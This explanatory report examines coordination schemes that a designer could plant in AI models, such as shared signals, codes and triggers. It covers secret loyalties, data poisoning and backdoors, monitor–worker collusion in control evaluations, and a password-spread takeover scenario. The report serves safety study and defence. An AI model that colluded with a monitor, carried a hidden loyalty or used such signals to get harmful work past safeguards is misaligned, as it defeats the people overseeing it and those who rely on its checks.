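# Coordination schemes planted in AI models by a designer

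## What a planted coordination scheme is

A planted coordination scheme is a signal, timing rule, code or meeting point that a designer trains into two or more AI models before deployment. The models can later act together without first working out how. The idea matters mainly in AI safety, where developers often use one model to check another's work. The check is useless if the two models cooperate against the people who rely on it.

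Models might also work out how to cooperate during a task, with no prior agreement. This is called on-the-spot coordination, or in-context coordination, and much of the dispute is about how much harder it is than following a scheme prepared in advance. Two people who agreed yesterday to meet under the station clock only have to remember the agreement, but if they lose each other in an unfamiliar city without a plan, each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too.

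### The "phase of the moon" cartel

A price-fixing case from the 1950s illustrates what prior agreement makes possible. Buyers of heavy electrical equipment in the United States expected the manufacturers, led by General Electric and Westinghouse, to compete for contracts through secret bids. Instead, the manufacturers took turns. The US Justice Department calls this practice bid rotation, in which all the conspirators submit bids but take turns submitting the lowest one.

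According to *Best Way Out*, Time's report on the court case, the executives spoke of a "phase of the moon" or "light of the moon" formula that set when each company would bid high and when it was its turn to bid low. Company memos and letters to the executives' homes used code numbers, with 1 for General Electric and 2 for Westinghouse. Prosecutors also accused the executives of meeting in hotels under assumed names. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) says that the actual phase of the moon on the date of the bid decided the winner, while Time reports only that the formula went by that name.

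On either account, each firm could work out its turn from the formula, while buyers who didn't have it saw one low price and several slightly higher ones, much as real competition might have produced. The firms still met despite the rota. The Ohio Attorney General counts 25 meetings among five of them between November 1958 and October 1959, at which they agreed on prices.

Time's *The Great Conspiracy* covers the sentencing of 29 companies and 44 executives. It traces the investigation of the scheme to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer and a large customer, which had grown suspicious of a run of almost identical bids. Some executives then agreed to testify in return for immunity, and the government needed their evidence to explain the arrangement and complete its case.

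A few years later, according to a study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), General Electric adopted a new pricing policy for turbine generators. If it gave one buyer a discount, it would give the same discount retroactively to everyone who had ordered in the previous six months. This made discounting expensive for General Electric. Westinghouse responded with similar changes in early 1964. The Justice Department investigated and found no evidence of a conspiracy, but it concluded that the two firms were using public announcements to hold to the same quoted price. It obtained changes to their consent agreements to stop them. So coordination was possible without a secret pact, at least for two large firms that knew each other well, but it relied on public announcements that investigators could also read.

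### The four ingredients

The cartel's arrangements had several parts, and a scheme for AI models could have the same ones. The table below lists each part and who has to supply it.

| Ingredient | What a designer can fix in advance | What an unaided model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal:** a mark showing that a partner is present or that the scheme is on | Which mark counts, and how each model responds to it | Whether an odd feature in another model's output is deliberate, and whether that model would notice one in return |
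| **Timing rule:** a rule for when to act and when to hold back | A condition that each model can check for itself | When the other model will move, at the risk of moving alone |
| **Code:** private meanings attached to words, numbers or other content | The same list of meanings at both ends | A convention that the other model will read the same way, worked out while others may be watching |
| **Meeting point:** a place or an option on which the models converge | One place or option, however arbitrary | The choice that the other model expects it to make |

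In the cartel, the moon formula was the timing rule, the company numbers were a code, and the hotels were meeting points. A request for bids served as a signal: when one arrived, every member knew that the rota now applied. A scheme does not need all four parts. For example, two models that respond to the same mark in the same way may not need a code.

The phrase "however arbitrary" in the table matters because a designer can pick an option that nobody would guess. Models without a plan have to rely on a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that parties who cannot communicate tend to choose because each expects the others to choose it. An observer can often guess that option too. An option that nobody would guess works as a shared secret, meaning information that the coordinating parties hold in advance and the observer lacks. A designer can also give models a key for steganography,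 which is hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary, so that they do not have to negotiate one in front of a monitor.

Someone other than the designer usually decides which tasks the models get, which tools they have and whether they ever interact, so a planted scheme has to fit circumstances its designer only partly foresaw.

### Engineered and naturally arising misalignment

Coordination between models does damage only if the models have a harmful goal or behaviour to coordinate on. Such a goal or behaviour is engineered misalignment if someone put it into a model on purpose, and naturally arising misalignment if training produced it without anyone intending it.

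The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes a goal's origin from its content and gives an example of each combination. An employee of an AI company might deliberately tamper with training data to make a model loyal to that employee, or an extremist might do so to insert an ideology. A badly designed reward might accidentally make a model loyal to the company's chief executive, or training might accidentally produce a drive for self-preservation. A planted coordination scheme is deliberate by definition, since it has a designer, but the designer need not be a person. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers, along with foreign powers and company insiders.

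Data poisoning, the route that gets most attention, means putting material into training data to change what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two stages at which it can happen. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, draws on public text, so outsiders can plant material in it, but they cannot be sure that the material will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour afterwards, relies mostly on private data, so an attacker generally needs access from inside the company but gets more control.

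An attacker might plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour trained into a model. The input that switches it on, called the trigger, may be a particular phrase or a kind of situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that infers from context that it is working on US government software and then introduces subtle security flaws. Because the behaviour stays dormant the rest of the time, ordinary testing may never reveal it.

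A secret loyalty is a different thing to plant. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without operators, auditors or users being told. That actor, which they call the principal, might be a state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful party. Their online summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Under that definition, which the rest of this report uses, a model that comes to favour its maker by accident is misaligned but does not have a secret loyalty.

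### Fixed signals and open-ended loyalties

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty becomes active. At the narrow end, only a specific password or environmental signal triggers it, and at the broad end, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction. Action breadth describes what the model then does. It may carry out one act fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability, or use its own judgment to choose whatever would serve the principal best.

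A fixed signal is narrow on both axes. When the agreed mark appears, the model does the agreed thing, and it doesn't need to understand why. An open-ended loyalty is broad on both axes and requires far more of the model. According to Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose a suitable act. The attacker supplies only the goal. Mixed forms are also possible, such as a loyalty that stays inactive until a password appears and then lets the model choose its methods.

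So far researchers have mostly studied the narrow kinds, using model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that others can study it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Lamerton and Roger, who in 2026 trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. According to the same source, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds.

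Both axes describe a single model, but coordination takes at least two. Two models with matching fixed signals have a complete scheme even if neither has a lasting goal. If they instead share an open-ended loyalty, they have a common goal but may not have a scheme. Unless the designer also planted a way for them to recognise each other, they would have to find one on the spot, like any other pair of models.

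A designer who can plant a loyalty in a model also has strong reason to give it a way to recognize other models that share the loyalty. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a principal who inserted one loyalty has probably inserted similar ones in other models or in other instances of the same model, so a loyal model would have allies. The number of loyal models might also grow without further work by the attacker. Forethought's example of a hidden goal includes spreading the loyalty to other powerful AI systems.

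### Cases in deployed systems

Each real-world case in Banerjee and Aarne and in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* involves one model. Neither work reports a planted scheme that links two or more deployed models. That is weak evidence that no such scheme exists, because anyone who planted one would have tried to hide it.

The clearest claim of a deliberate backdoor in a deployed model dates from 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim rests at least partly on the attacker's own word. Even if the claim is true, it involves one person and one model, which had no other model to recognise.

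The closest case to a secret loyalty in a publicly used model is even more ambiguous. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it searched for Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and described it as an unintended result of the model's information about its own origins. If so, the behaviour was accidental and does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, but it does show that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight without disclosure to users.

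### What the tests measure

The disputed tests concern one way of using AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The working model does the task, and the monitor checks its output. A trusted model is one that developers believe is safe enough to rely on for checking. It may be the monitor itself, or it may back up a more capable monitor that developers trust less.

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would hold if the working model were trying to cause harm. Testers assume that the model has bad intentions, without trying to establish whether it does, and measure how much harm gets past the safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne compare this approach to "zero trust" in network security, where passing one check does not make a user or device trusted from then on.

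If the monitor is a model that might also be misaligned, testers have to consider whether it would cooperate with the model it monitors. They can give the two models a task and see whether they collude, but the models can then rely only on what they work out during the test. A real attacker might have given them a signal months earlier. The attacker might also have tampered with the trusted model, which would be a common-mode compromise, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail.

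Views differ on whether safety tests that allow only on-the-spot coordination understate what a designed attack could do. One view is that they do, because a designer can study the defences, rehearse against them and plant allies before the test begins. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than naturally arising misalignment, because there is a culprit to catch, the list of possible principals is limited, and one attacker is unlikely to get into every AI company at once. A third view is that testers need not know where the misalignment came from, provided that a worst-case test gives the models every advantage an attacker could have given them.

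## The case that current tests understate a designed attack

Someone who planned to sabotage an AI company would not leave the models to work out their cooperation during a task. The case against tests that allow only on-the-spot coordination starts from that point, and it has five premises:

1. A designer can prepare offline, with outside computing power and repeated trials against audits that the designer knows about.
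2. A planted response can work as a trained association, so a model does not have to reason visibly when it fires.
3. A designer who has tampered with one model has probably planted the same thing in other models, or in other instances of the same model. A compromised model therefore has allies.
4. A test that allows only on-the-spot coordination gives the models none of these advantages.
5. The advantages would help models to get harm past the safeguards under test.

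Current tests measure how well safeguards work against a weaker opponent than a designed attack could produce, so a good result does not show that the safeguards would hold against a designed attack.

Writers on secret loyalties and data poisoning make the first three claims. The fourth follows from the definition of an on-the-spot test. The fifth and the conclusion are inferences, because these writers discuss how attackers might tamper with models but not the design of coordination tests.

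### Preparation against known audits

The essay introduced earlier that separates a misaligned goal's origin from its content argues that engineered misalignment has an intelligent adversary behind it. That adversary can learn how the defenders' techniques work and target them. An adversary that knows which audits a developer will run can run them too, and keep revising its method until the tampered model passes. It can also use computers that the developer never sees.

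Misalignment that arises naturally comes from a training process that has no information about the defences and no computing power beyond its own. A developer who retrains a model after every failed audit might still end up keeping whatever flaws the audit misses, but nobody is steering that process towards a particular flaw or rehearsing an attack.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this kind of preparation with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives break into a leading AI company and study how it filters its training data before they try to plant anything. The resulting coding model adds subtle security flaws to American software, rarely enough that they look like ordinary errors. The company discovers the compromise nine months after release. The scenario shows what Banerjee and Aarne consider plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone could do it.

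In a January 2026 Forethought research note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson leaves open how much rehearsal helps an attacker. He suggests that an attacker who can practise against the developer's audits may have a very strong advantage, in which case companies should perhaps restrict who knows the audits' details. The first premise is therefore stronger for an insider who has seen the audits and can prepare for them than for an outsider, who may have to guess.

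The same reasoning applies to coordination tests, although none of these sources makes the connection. A designer who knows what such a test usually contains can prepare two models for it and for each other, whereas models with no prior agreement have no such preparation.

### Fixed responses and chosen actions

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon distinguishes two kinds of tampering by who decides what the model does. With a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behaviour during training, and the model carries out that trained association. Kwon puts more elaborate backdoors in the same class, including those triggered by the meaning of a text rather than a particular string of words, because the behaviour is still fixed. A model with a secret loyalty decides for itself what to do by reasoning about what would serve a goal.

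The distinction affects how much a monitor can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. A model that chooses its own moment to act has to keep deliberating, even on the many occasions when it does nothing. Kwon argues that this deliberation may leave traces in the written reasoning or in the model's internal activity. A trained association requires no deliberation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly suggests that narrow loyalties that work through a direct statistical link to a trigger may leave less detectable traces inside the model.

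Both works are about single models, but the point also applies to pairs. Models that coordinate on the spot have to work out a plan, and if any of that planning appears in their written reasoning, a monitor may catch them before they act. Two models trained to respond to the same mark can skip the planning.

A planted scheme can combine a fixed response with an action the model chooses, as a password-triggered loyalty does in a single model. In a scheme for two models, the designer could fix how the models recognise each other and leave the rest to their judgment. Suppose one model writes software and another reviews it. The designer cannot know which programs they will work on, but does not need to. Once each recognises the other as a partner, the first can choose a harmful change that suits the program and the second can approve it.

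This combination removes the hardest part of on-the-spot coordination, finding out whether a partner exists. But once the models choose their own actions, they are deliberating again, and a monitor can look for that deliberation. Schemes that adapt more to new circumstances require more reasoning, so the second premise applies fully only to simple schemes, such as one in which the reviewing model approves anything that carries the mark.

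The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Kwon concedes in a footnote that a model might write out a goal as a learned response and then follow it, which would be partly association and partly reasoning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the paper on the tampered Qwen models, places backdoors and secret loyalties on a single spectrum. A fixed-trigger backdoor turns into a kind of secret loyalty as the hidden behaviour activates in a wider range of circumstances.

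Some kinds of planted scheme may be harder for designers to build than others. Banerjee and Aarne say basic backdoors are already feasible. They judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for sophisticated secret loyalties, but thought models might acquire these in the near future. If they are right, the fixed parts of a planted scheme are the more immediate concern.

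### Allies

According to the essay on the origin and content of misaligned goals, a secretly loyal model has allies that a model with an accidental goal lacks. If a model's accidental goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to use the essay's example, nobody else shares that goal, so the model has to manipulate people or find something to offer them. A loyal model shares its goal with its principal, who may have money, political power, legal protection and access to other people and AI systems. Its allies also include other models with the same loyalty, which the essay says are likely to exist.

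The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Instances of one model are copies, so if training accidentally gives the model a harmful goal, every instance may have it. Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. It considers systems that seek power for other AIs as well as for themselves. A model with an accidental goal may therefore have potential allies.

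A model that acquired a goal by accident would still have to identify other instances that share it. Two such instances might each be unsure about the other, and one that approached the wrong model could expose itself. A designer can remove that uncertainty by giving both models a signal in advance, which matters more for coordination than the shared goal itself.

In one scenario in Davidson's note, an AI company has automated almost all its research and development, and its model has a hidden loyalty that stays inactive until the model sees a password. An insider introduces the password while the model is in use. The instances that see it pass it on to the instances they work with, until most are serving the principal. They then tamper with the development of future models to make those secretly loyal too, and the later models eventually seize power. Davidson adds that, in a related attack,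 a password might also take over the monitoring models that would otherwise report it.

The scenario is a threat model, and Forethought labels the whole note as rough research and says it has limited confidence in it. Davidson believes such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development.

Even so, the third premise is easier to satisfy in this scenario than it first appears. The attacker tampers with one model and gets many allies, because every instance is a copy. The instances also do not have to persuade one another, since each can tell from the password which side the other is on. If testers put two untampered copies of a model together and watch for collusion, the test includes no equivalent of the password.

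### From a stronger attacker to a weaker test

Suppose a developer gives a working model and a monitor a long series of tasks, and they never collude successfully. Either the models had no intention of cooperating, or they intended to and failed to find a way. A control evaluation sets the first explanation aside by assuming bad intentions. It therefore measures how well the models can find each other and agree on a plan without help, but a designer would have settled both in advance.

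This reasoning, which supports the fifth premise, is plausible but does not hold for every set of safeguards. If people check each important output themselves, or if a trusted model that the attacker has not reached would catch the harmful act anyway, the working model and the monitor may gain very little from perfect coordination. The test's result would then be correct for a designed attack even though the test left out the planted scheme.

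The argument also doesn't establish how much an on-the-spot test understates the danger. The understatement is slight if two models can agree on a plan during a task almost as well as they could follow one prepared for them. But if they nearly always fail without prior agreement, a reassuring result is weak evidence of what a designer could achieve. In either case, the test may fairly measure naturally arising misalignment, for which nobody has prepared a scheme.

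### The two premises most open to doubt

The claim about allies matters most because a coordination scheme needs at least two parties. Without a second compromised model, preparation and trained responses help only an attacker who relies on one model. Yet the essay presents the claim only as likely and gives no evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in getting allies.

Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that one attacker is unlikely to get into every AI company, which counts against this case. But Banerjee allows for two exceptions. One actor might still compromise every company, or one company might pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists to check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not.

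How much this objection matters depends on where the models come from. If the working model and the monitor come from different companies, the attacker has to succeed twice, and the third premise looks weak. If they come from the same company, one insider might be able to tamper with both. If they are instances of the same model, tampering once is enough, and Banerjee's point about competing companies does not apply.

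The claim about preparation is also doubtful, because a tampered model can pass every rehearsal and still fail its designer in use. In Banerjee's example, an attacker wants a model to lean subtly towards North Korea's positions on a few subjects. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would make the tampering much easier to notice.

Banerjee does not expect this to be a serious obstacle. Banerjee notes that the planted loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* and *Phantom Transfer* worked as intended and did not affect other behaviour. Kwon is more cautious about *Phantom Transfer*, which planted a favourable attitude towards a country. Kwon argues that there is a large gap between a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country and one that works out how to advance British interests while avoiding detection.

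A reader of Kwon's post objected that the gap is smaller than it looks, since models already contain information about who the likely principals are, what they want and how a loyal agent would behave. Kwon accepted that models have this information but replied that giving a model a lasting disposition to act on it is still harder than training a fixed response. Kwon said experiments would be needed to determine how much harder it is.

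Coordination requires more of the designer than either study tested. The planted response has to work in two models, and both have to react to the same situation in compatible ways. The designer can rehearse the two models together, but only on tasks they thought to include.

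## The case that a designed attack is easier to stop

A planted scheme is dangerous only if someone gets it into the models and nobody finds it. Inserting the scheme and keeping it hidden both expose an attacker to risks that have no equivalent when misalignment arises naturally. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than naturally arising misalignment. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes four more arguments, some of which overlap with Banerjee's.

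Banerjee concludes that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than the alternative, but still not easy, and that the difference helps only if AI companies put the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place. He is not confident that they are doing so. At one point he calls the defence "strictly easier", which is too strong, because a designer can rehearse against known audits, and that makes the defence harder.

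### The attacker's way in

An attacker starts outside the process that produces a model and has to change something in it, such as the training data, the human ratings used in training, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). The essay on intentional loyalties points out that defenders control the boundary the attacker must cross, which it calls an interface. They can restrict access or require several people to approve each change. If an attacker gets through, the tampering may leave traces in access logs, stored data or the history of code changes. The essay cites an exercise in which auditors identified a deliberately planted goal after they found the training data behind it. Strengthening the boundary does not prevent naturally arising misalignment, which doesn't cross it.

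Banerjee thinks defenders may be able to concentrate on a single point of entry. He expects planting a loyalty to be too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI. He also expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research themselves, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. The attacker would therefore write instructions for an automated AI researcher, in something close to ordinary language and in enough detail to direct the work. Defenders could look for those instructions in the logs of people's conversations with AI systems. This would be far more manageable than checking the AI systems' own output, which may become very hard to follow as they grow more capable.

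The argument depends on his forecast that attackers will "most likely" use automated researchers and "probably" could not easily disguise the instructions. An attacker who prepares the poisoned data on outside computers, with an outside model, would leave no such instructions in the company's logs.

Some attackers also barely use the interface. An outsider who plants text on public websites mainly has to get past the company's data filter. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text could still let through enough for an attacker to plant a basic backdoor in a very large model, even if poisoned text made up only about 0.0003% of the training data. They extrapolate from experiments on models hundreds of times smaller, so the figure is rough.

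Company executives are harder to stop because they may control the interface themselves. Banerjee worries most about state actors and the leaders of AI companies, and he notes that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements. Banerjee and Aarne write that executives can also pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The interface argument therefore applies much more strongly to a junior employee acting alone than to the chief executive.

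A model that is already loyal to a principal might also tamper with other models. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that such a model can help its principal in many ways but can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with the development of other models. Defenders therefore know which systems to watch most closely. Kwon adds that this works only if the models doing the watching are trustworthy.

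### Knowing what to look for

Banerjee suggests that a method for planting a loyalty might also lead to a method for detecting one. Defenders with at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker could use the same procedure on their own models, study the marks it leaves, and look for those marks in other models. They would have no such procedure to copy if the misalignment had arisen naturally. The attacker also needs some way to check that the loyalty has taken hold, and defenders might discover the same check.

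He claims only that such a pairing is possible, not that it is likely. Defenders would first have to learn or guess which procedure the attacker used. The attacker's own check might also depend on a password the defenders don't have.

His argument about principals is more concrete. Every secret loyalty serves somebody, and he thinks there are few plausible candidates. He roughly estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals among senior officials in adversarial states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies, plus another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones among technical insiders at the leading companies. His reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An auditor can ask whether a model is loyal to a particular person or government, rather than whether it has any hidden goal at all. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious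 but Addressable Threat* also treats the existence of a specific principal as an advantage for defenders.

The essay on intentional loyalties suggests testing whether a model becomes more willing to carry out a harmful request when it believes a particular person is asking. It concedes that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass the more obvious tests of this kind.

Testing each name also takes a lot of work. Kwon contrasts it with checking a suspected backdoor trigger, which takes one input and a look at the output. To test for loyalty, auditors have to observe the model in many different situations and separate systematic favouritism from random variation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that they would need comparison cases with other people or organisations, and that the model might recognise the test. Auditors may miss the loyalty even when they have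 the right name. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, knowing the principal improved detection, but detection remained low overall.

A loyal model may also be vulnerable because it needs to recognise its principal, whose interests change and whose instructions it may have to treat differently from anyone else's. The essay suggests that the model might rely on a password, information that only the principal should have, writing style or context. In each case, defenders could try to impersonate the principal and watch what the model does. They couldn't do this with a model whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it has no principal.

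How well this works depends on how the model recognises its principal. Defenders may be able to imitate a well-known person's style, but a random password is much harder to guess. A model with a good general understanding of what its principal wants might also go a long time without needing contact.

### What the attacker has to lose

People who might tamper with a model have careers, money and freedom to lose, and they may not try if they expect the penalty to outweigh the benefit. The essay on intentional loyalties points out that a training process cannot weigh penalties, so the threat of punishment has no effect on misalignment that arises naturally.

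Banerjee adds that defenders have to catch a loyalty only once for each principal. If they trace it to a researcher, the company can fire that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with much more confidence that the problem is gone. Catching an accidentally misaligned model gives no such assurance, because the same causes may produce the same result in the next training run.

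He concedes that this works less well against states. Their hackers are skilled, hard to remove completely from a network and hard to prosecute, although identifying them still makes another attempt harder. Banerjee and Aarne say a state would likely face diplomatic repercussions and possibly sanctions.

Even an employee who corrupts a model may not face a clear criminal charge. Banerjee and Aarne say that the Economic Espionage Act, a US law, clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, no court has yet decided whether that law covers employees who corrupt a model they have legitimate access to.

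Proof may be difficult too, since a model can also favour someone by accident. According to the essay, the more prominent a person is in the training data, the less incriminating a model's loyalty to them is. This weakens deterrence for many of the people on Banerjee's high-priority list, since heads of government and leaders of AI companies appear constantly in training data. A loyalty that seems designed to stay hidden would be harder to explain away. An employee might claim that it leaked from a legitimate experiment on a model organism, but that story would probably not survive scrutiny, according to the essay.

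Attackers can also fail by giving a model a different loyalty from the one they wanted. They need the model to have one specific goal, and they need to be confident that it does. AI developers face a version of the same problem when they try to make models behave as intended. The essay argues that if this problem is very hard, it will stop more deliberate attacks than accidents. An attacker might hand power to apparently loyal systems and then discover that the systems were pursuing something else.

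That prospect should discourage a cautious attacker, but according to the essay, few attackers are likely to be cautious enough. It suggests that some might accept a 90% risk of losing control to AI in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Even if the attack fails, the defenders may be left with a model that has a harmful goal nobody chose.

### Checks between companies

Banerjee's remaining reason is that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, because one attacker would have to get into each company. A government that suspects one model could give the same problem to models from several companies and have them check one another's answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend buying AI systems from more than one supplier, as does *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

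He thinks naturally arising misalignment is more likely than a designed attack to affect every company at once. If alignment is extremely hard, they will all fail, and if it is trivially easy, they will all succeed. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, one company might produce a safe model while its competitors do not. This comparison assumes that attacks on different companies are independent, which is an open question.

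Banerjee's two exceptions are a single attacker inside every company and one company far ahead of the rest. Better security would make the first less likely, but he has no good answer to the second. Governments usually use antitrust law against a dominant company, but he thinks using it against a company that won on merit would go against the law's purpose. He concludes that cross-checking is worth doing but probably won't be enough.

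### From a loyalty to a coordination scheme

Neither Banerjee nor the essay discusses coordination schemes, so applying their arguments to one requires inference. Most of those arguments concern whether tampering happens and whether anyone discovers it before it does harm. A control evaluation assumes bad intentions, so even if Banerjee is right that attacks are comparatively easy to prevent, a test that allows only on-the-spot coordination could understate the damage from an attack that got through.

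The arguments about how an attacker gains access apply to a coordination scheme with little change, and may even be stronger. Someone who plants a signal has to go through the same interface as someone who plants a loyalty. An attacker who has to tamper with the working model and the monitor separately goes through it at least twice, and may leave a trace each time.

The short list of principals is much less useful here. A reviewing model can approve any code with a certain mark without any information about who benefits, and the mark doesn't have to refer to anyone. An auditor could work through all 2,000 names and find nothing, because the model isn't loyal to any of them. If the models also share a loyalty, the list might help the auditor find that loyalty but not the mark.

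A fixed signal gives defenders something else to search for. Kwon describes a method called Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change to an input that pushes a model towards a particular answer. Finding such a change can reveal a trigger even when the defenders know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. But the method checks each label a model can assign, and a model that writes code or prose has no short list of labels. Researchers have also developed triggers to evade it.

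A designer who uses a simple signal also has less need to give the models the right goal. The two models only have to respond to a mark in compatible ways, and neither has to understand or care about anyone's interests. Kwon expects a loyalty that holds across many situations to require considerably more poisoned data than a fixed trigger, so data filters would probably have less to catch in a simple scheme. But if the models have to choose their own harmful actions after recognising each other, the designer again needs them to pursue the right goal.

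Partners in a scheme have to recognise each other, so in principle a defender could still impersonate one, but only with the right mark. With a list of likely principals, defenders at least know whom to impersonate, whereas a designer can choose a mark that nobody would guess. Impersonation is therefore a poor way to discover an unknown scheme. It is much more useful once defenders have found the mark, because they can present it to every other model they use and see which ones respond.

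A coordination scheme is easier to find than a loyalty in a single model in one respect: it has to exist in at least two models, and auditors could find it in any of them. If auditors had a 20% chance of finding it in each model, and the searches were independent, their chance of finding it at least once would be 36% with two models and 67% with five. Real searches would not be independent, because a method that misses the signal in one model may well miss it in the others. If the models are identical copies, examining the weights of more than one adds nothing.

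Finding the signal in one model may still expose the whole scheme, because its partners need a matching signal to coordinate with it. Defenders can start with whichever model is easiest to examine, which may be a small monitor rather than the most capable model. The electrical equipment cartel had a similar weakness, since a few executives who agreed to testify could explain the whole arrangement. A designer could limit the damage by giving different pairs of models different signals, but models from different pairs could not then recognise each other.

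A recovered signal would also be unusually good evidence of tampering, because two separately trained models are very unlikely to develop matching responses to the same arbitrary mark by accident. It would be much weaker evidence of who was responsible, because it need not contain anything that identifies a beneficiary. To punish the attacker and prevent another attempt, investigators would still have to trace the tampering through the company's records.

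## The case that a worst-case test need not ask where misalignment came from

Tracing a planted signal to whoever put it there could take months, and the developer still has models to run in the meantime. A third view holds that the developer can protect itself without knowing who planted it. If its safeguards hold against the most harmful behaviour a model could show, it doesn't matter whether an attacker, a badly designed reward or an accident produced that behaviour. Testers only have to find the worst case and check whether the safeguards stop it. However, the worst a model could do depends partly on what somebody has prepared it to do.

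### One defence for every source of compromise

Banerjee and Aarne come close to this view, although they discuss tampering in general rather than coordination tests. Their four kinds of attacker are states, company insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems. A misaligned AI system may have acquired its goal by accident and then tampered with its successor's training, so the list already covers both accidental and deliberate origins.

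They recommend four defences against all of these attackers. Three aim to prevent or detect corruption of the model: securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data and examining the finished model. The fourth, AI control, is a safeguard in case the other three have failed. A developer who follows its zero-trust principle keeps monitoring the model's actions and reasoning after release, restricts it to narrow tasks and runs it in an isolated environment. None of these measures requires the developer to know who or what corrupted the model.

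*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the reasoning more exact by considering harmful goals that start out rare and spread through an AI system's long-term memory. Control assumes a model that is actively working against the safeguards, which the post calls "strictly more dangerous", so safeguards that hold against such a model also hold against the spreading goal. The same reasoning applies to any two threats if one opponent can do everything the other can, but only from the stronger opponent to the weaker. Safeguards that stop a model that has to plan for itself may therefore still fail against one that somebody has prepared.

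A developer may also be unable to establish the origin. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. It could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in its incident, and its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. A safeguard that worked only when the developer knew the cause would have been of little use here.

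Banerjee and Aarne call control the least developed of their four approaches and say that no single method provides complete protection. They also recommend research into systems that must independently agree before a high-stakes action, but these systems would no longer be independent if an attacker had compromised all of them.

### Two sets of strategies

Let C be the set of strategies that models can reach from their prompts, meaning everything they could work out or follow given the text in front of them. Let T be the set they can reach when someone can also alter their training. Anyone who can alter the training can also leave it alone, so T contains every strategy in C. If *h*(*s*) is the harm that gets past a given set of safeguards when the models follow strategy *s*, then:

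**max *h*(*s*) over T ≥ max *h*(*s*) over C**

The inequality follows from the definitions, and the gap can be zero, since a bigger set can have the same maximum. But the inequality limits what a test over C can establish. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst strategy in C gets 2 harmful acts in 100 past the safeguards. The worst case over T is then 2 plus an unknown gap. The test was a good guide if the gap is 1 but badly misleading if it is 40. Testers also search C imperfectly, so even the 2 may be too low.

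The gap can differ between sets of safeguards, so a developer who uses a test over C to choose between two sets may pick the one that is worse against a designed attack.

An argument in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how such a gap can arise. Anthropic argues that if the model attacked at all, it would probably attack more than once, giving the company several chances to detect it through monitoring. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, it is only 44% with three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as *n* grows. Otherwise, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

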